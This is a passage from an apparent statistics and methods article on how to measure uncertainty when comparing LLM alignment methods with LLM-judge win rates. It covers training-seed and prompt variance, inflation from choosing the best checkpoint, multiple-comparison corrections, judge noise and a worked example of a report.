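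These intervals may also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Even a fixed policy's harmlessness win rate would vary by 1.1 to 1.3 points across separate random draws of 1,000 prompts from a large pool. All eight published ± values for this task are smaller, perhaps because the three runs answered the same prompts or because separate draws from a small test set overlapped. With one policy per method, a lead of 0.95 points would exceed the margin from prompt sampling only if the two policies' verdicts differed on fewer than about 2.3% of prompts. Three runs per method relax this condition somewhat, but DAR's lead over IPO is still weaker evidence than it appears in the table.

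DAR's larger leads are much more secure. Its summaries beat RLOO's by 18 points, far more than seeds or prompts could plausibly explain, although the judge's biases might explain part of the gap. The result for PPO on summaries, 65.87% ± 5.23%, is the least certain, with a t interval from 53% to 79%. He and colleagues searched 16 combinations of PPO settings on the helpfulness data and report that PPO was sensitive to them, so this result may reflect poor settings for summaries as well as unlucky seeds.

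A correction for multiple comparisons reduces false findings but makes real differences harder to detect. Li also compared 19 variants with ordinary DPO, using five seeds each, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. No variant was significantly better. The best one led by 4.1 points with a p-value of 0.013, above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. Li states that five seeds give 80% power for effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations, but the standard calculation gives only about 20%, even before the correction. Reaching 80% would take an effect of about two standard deviations. Because the power was low and some of the runs had the seed bug, the sweep doesn't show that the variants are equally good.

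Chandrahas recommends correcting for every comparison researchers make, including those they don't report. A researcher with one main question can avoid most of the resulting loss of statistical power by naming that comparison before seeing the results.

### Reporting the best checkpoint

He and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each method from runs with 15 to 20 of them. Suppose $k$ checkpoints are equally good and each measured win rate has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the best measured result exceeds the true win rate by about

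$$c_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent standard normal values, 1.74 for 15 and 1.87 for 20. At a win rate of 90% on 1,000 prompts, $\sigma$ is 0.95 points. Independent errors would inflate the result by 1.6 to 1.8 points, about as much as DAR's lead over SLiC on helpfulness.

The actual inflation is probably smaller. Checkpoints of one run answer the same prompts with similar policies, so their errors are correlated. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the inflation to about 0.8 points. Early checkpoints are also often clearly worse and have no real chance of being selected. If He and colleagues chose checkpoints by their average over the three seeds, averaging had already removed some of the noise.

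Much of the inflation cancels when every method gets the same number of tries. Less of it cancels if one method improves steadily while another stays level for ten checkpoints, because the level method has more checkpoints that could score highest by luck. The inflation also depends on how often the method wins, since $\sigma$ is only 0.4 points at a win rate of 98%.

Choosing the checkpoint on separate prompts solves this problem. A researcher could use 300 validation prompts to pick a checkpoint for each run, then score only that checkpoint on the test prompts. That checkpoint may not be the best one, but luck on the validation prompts doesn't raise the test score. Deciding in advance to use the final checkpoint, as *QLPO* does in its seed experiment, also works.

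The same problem arises with other settings. In an ablation on random helpfulness test prompts, DAR did best with a total regularisation of 0.05 and a weight limit of 20, and the main experiment uses both values. It is unclear from the paper whether the ablation came first. If it did, and the two sets of prompts overlapped, the choice of settings may have raised DAR's result slightly.

### One model for seeds and prompts

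A single formula can show whether more runs or more prompts would make a result more precise. Let $j_{s,i}$ be the judge score on prompt $i$ for the policy trained with seed $s$:

$$j_{s,i}=\mu+a_s+b_i+c_{s,i}+e_{s,i}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the method's average and $a_s$ is how much better or worse than average the policy with seed $s$ is. Prompt difficulty is $b_i$, and $c_{s,i}$ is the interaction, meaning that a particular policy does unusually well or badly on a particular prompt. The last term is random variation in the response and the judge's score. If these terms are independent and $S$ policies answer the same $n$ prompts once, the variance of the overall mean is

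$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2}{Sn}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 between seeds and 1.5 between prompts on a 10-point scale. Leaving out the last term, the standard errors are:

| Training runs | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.060 |
| 3 | Unlimited | 0.058 |
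| 10 | 1,000 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.035 |

With three runs, the standard error cannot fall below 0.058, however many prompts are used. Adding seven runs and keeping the original 1,000 prompts reduces it to about the same value. Including the omitted term makes little difference here. If $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_e$ are both 1.0, the standard error for three runs and 1,000 prompts rises from 0.075 to 0.079.

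Seeds matter even more when comparing two methods on the same prompts, because much of the prompt difficulty cancels and the seed effects don't. If the methods' prompt effects have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{2\,(0.10)^2}{3}+\frac{2\,(1.5)^2(1-0.8)}{1000}=0.0067+0.0009=0.0076.$$

The standard error is 0.087, and training seeds account for 88% of the variance. Unlimited prompts would reduce the standard error only to 0.082, so another training run would reduce it more than scoring thousands of extra prompts.

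In practice, the run averages already include the seed effects and the last term of the variance. The prompt effects don't show up in their spread, because every run shares them. To include both, a researcher can average the difference between the methods over the runs for each prompt and calculate the standard error of those $n$ averages. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the run means and $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the per-prompt average differences, then

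$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{S}+\frac{s_D^2}{n}.$$

This counts the small last term twice, which makes the interval slightly too wide. The t multiplier should be based on the number of seeds, because the estimate of seed variation is the least reliable. Bootstrapping three runs instead underestimates the variance by a third on average, which corresponds to a standard error about 18% too small, and it doesn't make up for the missing t multiplier.

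### Asking the judge again

A judge may give the same answer a different score on a second call. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on 29 questions, each with two good answers. Each judge scored every answer 50 times at temperature 1 on a 10-point scale, and scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60.

That is a lot of noise for one response but very little for an average over a test set. With three runs and 1,000 prompts, it adds $0.36/3000=0.00012$ to a variance of 0.0056 in the example above. Judging each response ten times would remove nine tenths of this added variance but lower the standard error only from 0.0755 to 0.0748.

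The same judges also chose between the two answers to each question 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that question. The rate was 6% or less for half the questions, but close to 50% for some. Yagubyan warns that a benchmark with 100 questions would contain about 14 wrong outcomes per run, enough to reverse close rankings. But random errors go in both directions, so they partly cancel out in the win rate. If each of 100 verdicts has a 13.6% chance of flipping, the win rate has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. With 1,000 prompts, this falls to about 1.1 points.

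Yagubyan recommends 20 trials per question for published work, which is good advice when the verdict on a single question matters. When comparing alignment methods, it is better to use those 20 judge calls on 20 different prompts.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this noise but doesn't always remove it. In Yagubyan's experiment, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small differences in how the provider's computers process each request, but the experiment also randomised the order of the answers between trials, so some flips may be due to position bias.

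Norman and colleagues also used temperature 0 and turned off response caching, because reusing stored answers would make a judge look perfectly repeatable. Across 16 judges, the average test-retest reliability was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on the harder JudgeBench.

### Changes that more calls don't average away

Changing the judge's prompt can shift many scores in the same direction. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), the judge Qwen3-32B's agreement with the correct labels varied by at most 0.6 points across three temperatures, but fell by 4.8 to 6.5 points when a one-sentence instruction replaced a detailed rubric. With another judge and another model's responses, the prompt's effect differed in size and, on hard questions, in direction. Yagubyan found that switching between two prompts with essentially the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

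Changing the judge model can affect scores more than rerunning the same judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, had three judges score the same outputs. The standard deviation between judges was two to four times that of a single judge over ten runs. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in how strictly judges scored accounted for more than 94% of the variance of MT-Bench averages in the standard setup.

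If a judge is equally strict towards two methods, its strictness doesn't affect the difference between their mean scores. The reliability of the comparison therefore depends on how much that difference changes with the judge. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) rescored two pairs of models with a second judge. The difference stayed nearly the same for one pair, but the ranking reversed for the other.

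Suppose A's lead over B varies with a standard deviation of 0.10 across reasonable wordings of the judge's prompt. Scoring every response 100 times with one wording would not reduce this uncertainty, but averaging over four wordings would halve it. With only one wording, including this uncertainty raises the standard error of the comparison above from 0.087 to 0.13.

| Source of variation | More calls per response | More prompts | More training runs |
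|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's random variation | Reduce it | Reduce it | Reduce it |
| Policy's sampled responses | No effect | Reduce it | Reduce it |
| Prompt difficulty | No effect | Reduce it | No effect |
| Policy unusually good or bad on some prompts | No effect | Reduce it | Reduce it |
| Training seed | No effect | No effect | Reduce it |
| Judge's prompt, version or model | No effect | No effect | No effect |

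A silent update to a hosted judge is especially harmful if it happens between scoring one method and scoring another. Scoring all methods in the same period, in mixed order, prevents the update from favouring one of them. Rescoring a few old responses at the start of each batch can show whether the judge has changed.

### A worked report for one comparison

Suppose a researcher compares two invented methods, A and B, on TL;DR with three runs each. A's run means are 7.42, 7.31 and 7.50, and B's are 7.18, 7.05 and 7.10. The averages are 7.41 and 7.11, with standard deviations of 0.095 and 0.066. The per-prompt average differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 over 1,000 prompts, so

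$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.095^2+0.066^2}{3}+\frac{1.2^2}{1000}}=0.077.$$

Welch's formula gives 3.5 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of about 2.9, so the 95% interval is 0.30 ± 0.22. The report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Method A gets higher judge scores than method B on TL;DR posts |
| Training | Three runs per method; seeds vary the fine-tuning, data order and sampled responses |
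| Checkpoint | One per run, chosen on 300 separate validation posts |
| Test prompts | 1,000 random posts, the same for all six policies, one summary per post |
| Judge | Exact model version, full prompt, 1-to-10 scale, temperature 0, one call per summary, dates of scoring; not used in training |
| Missing scores | 0 of 6,000 |
| Run means, A | 7.42, 7.31, 7.50 |
| Run means, B | 7.18, 7.05, 7.10 |
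| Difference, A minus B | 0.30 (standard error 0.077) |
| 95% interval | 0.08 to 0.52, including seeds and prompts |
| Other comparisons | None; the researchers chose this one before training |
| Other judge prompts | Difference of 0.26 with a second wording |
| Human labels | None, so the result describes this judge's scores |

The number of other comparisons can change the conclusion. If this were one of seven, a Bonferroni correction would widen the interval to about −0.1 to 0.7, which includes zero. Miller also recommends reporting the correlation between the two models' scores, which helps other researchers plan their sample sizes. A file with the seed, prompt, response and score for every row would let readers check the calculation.
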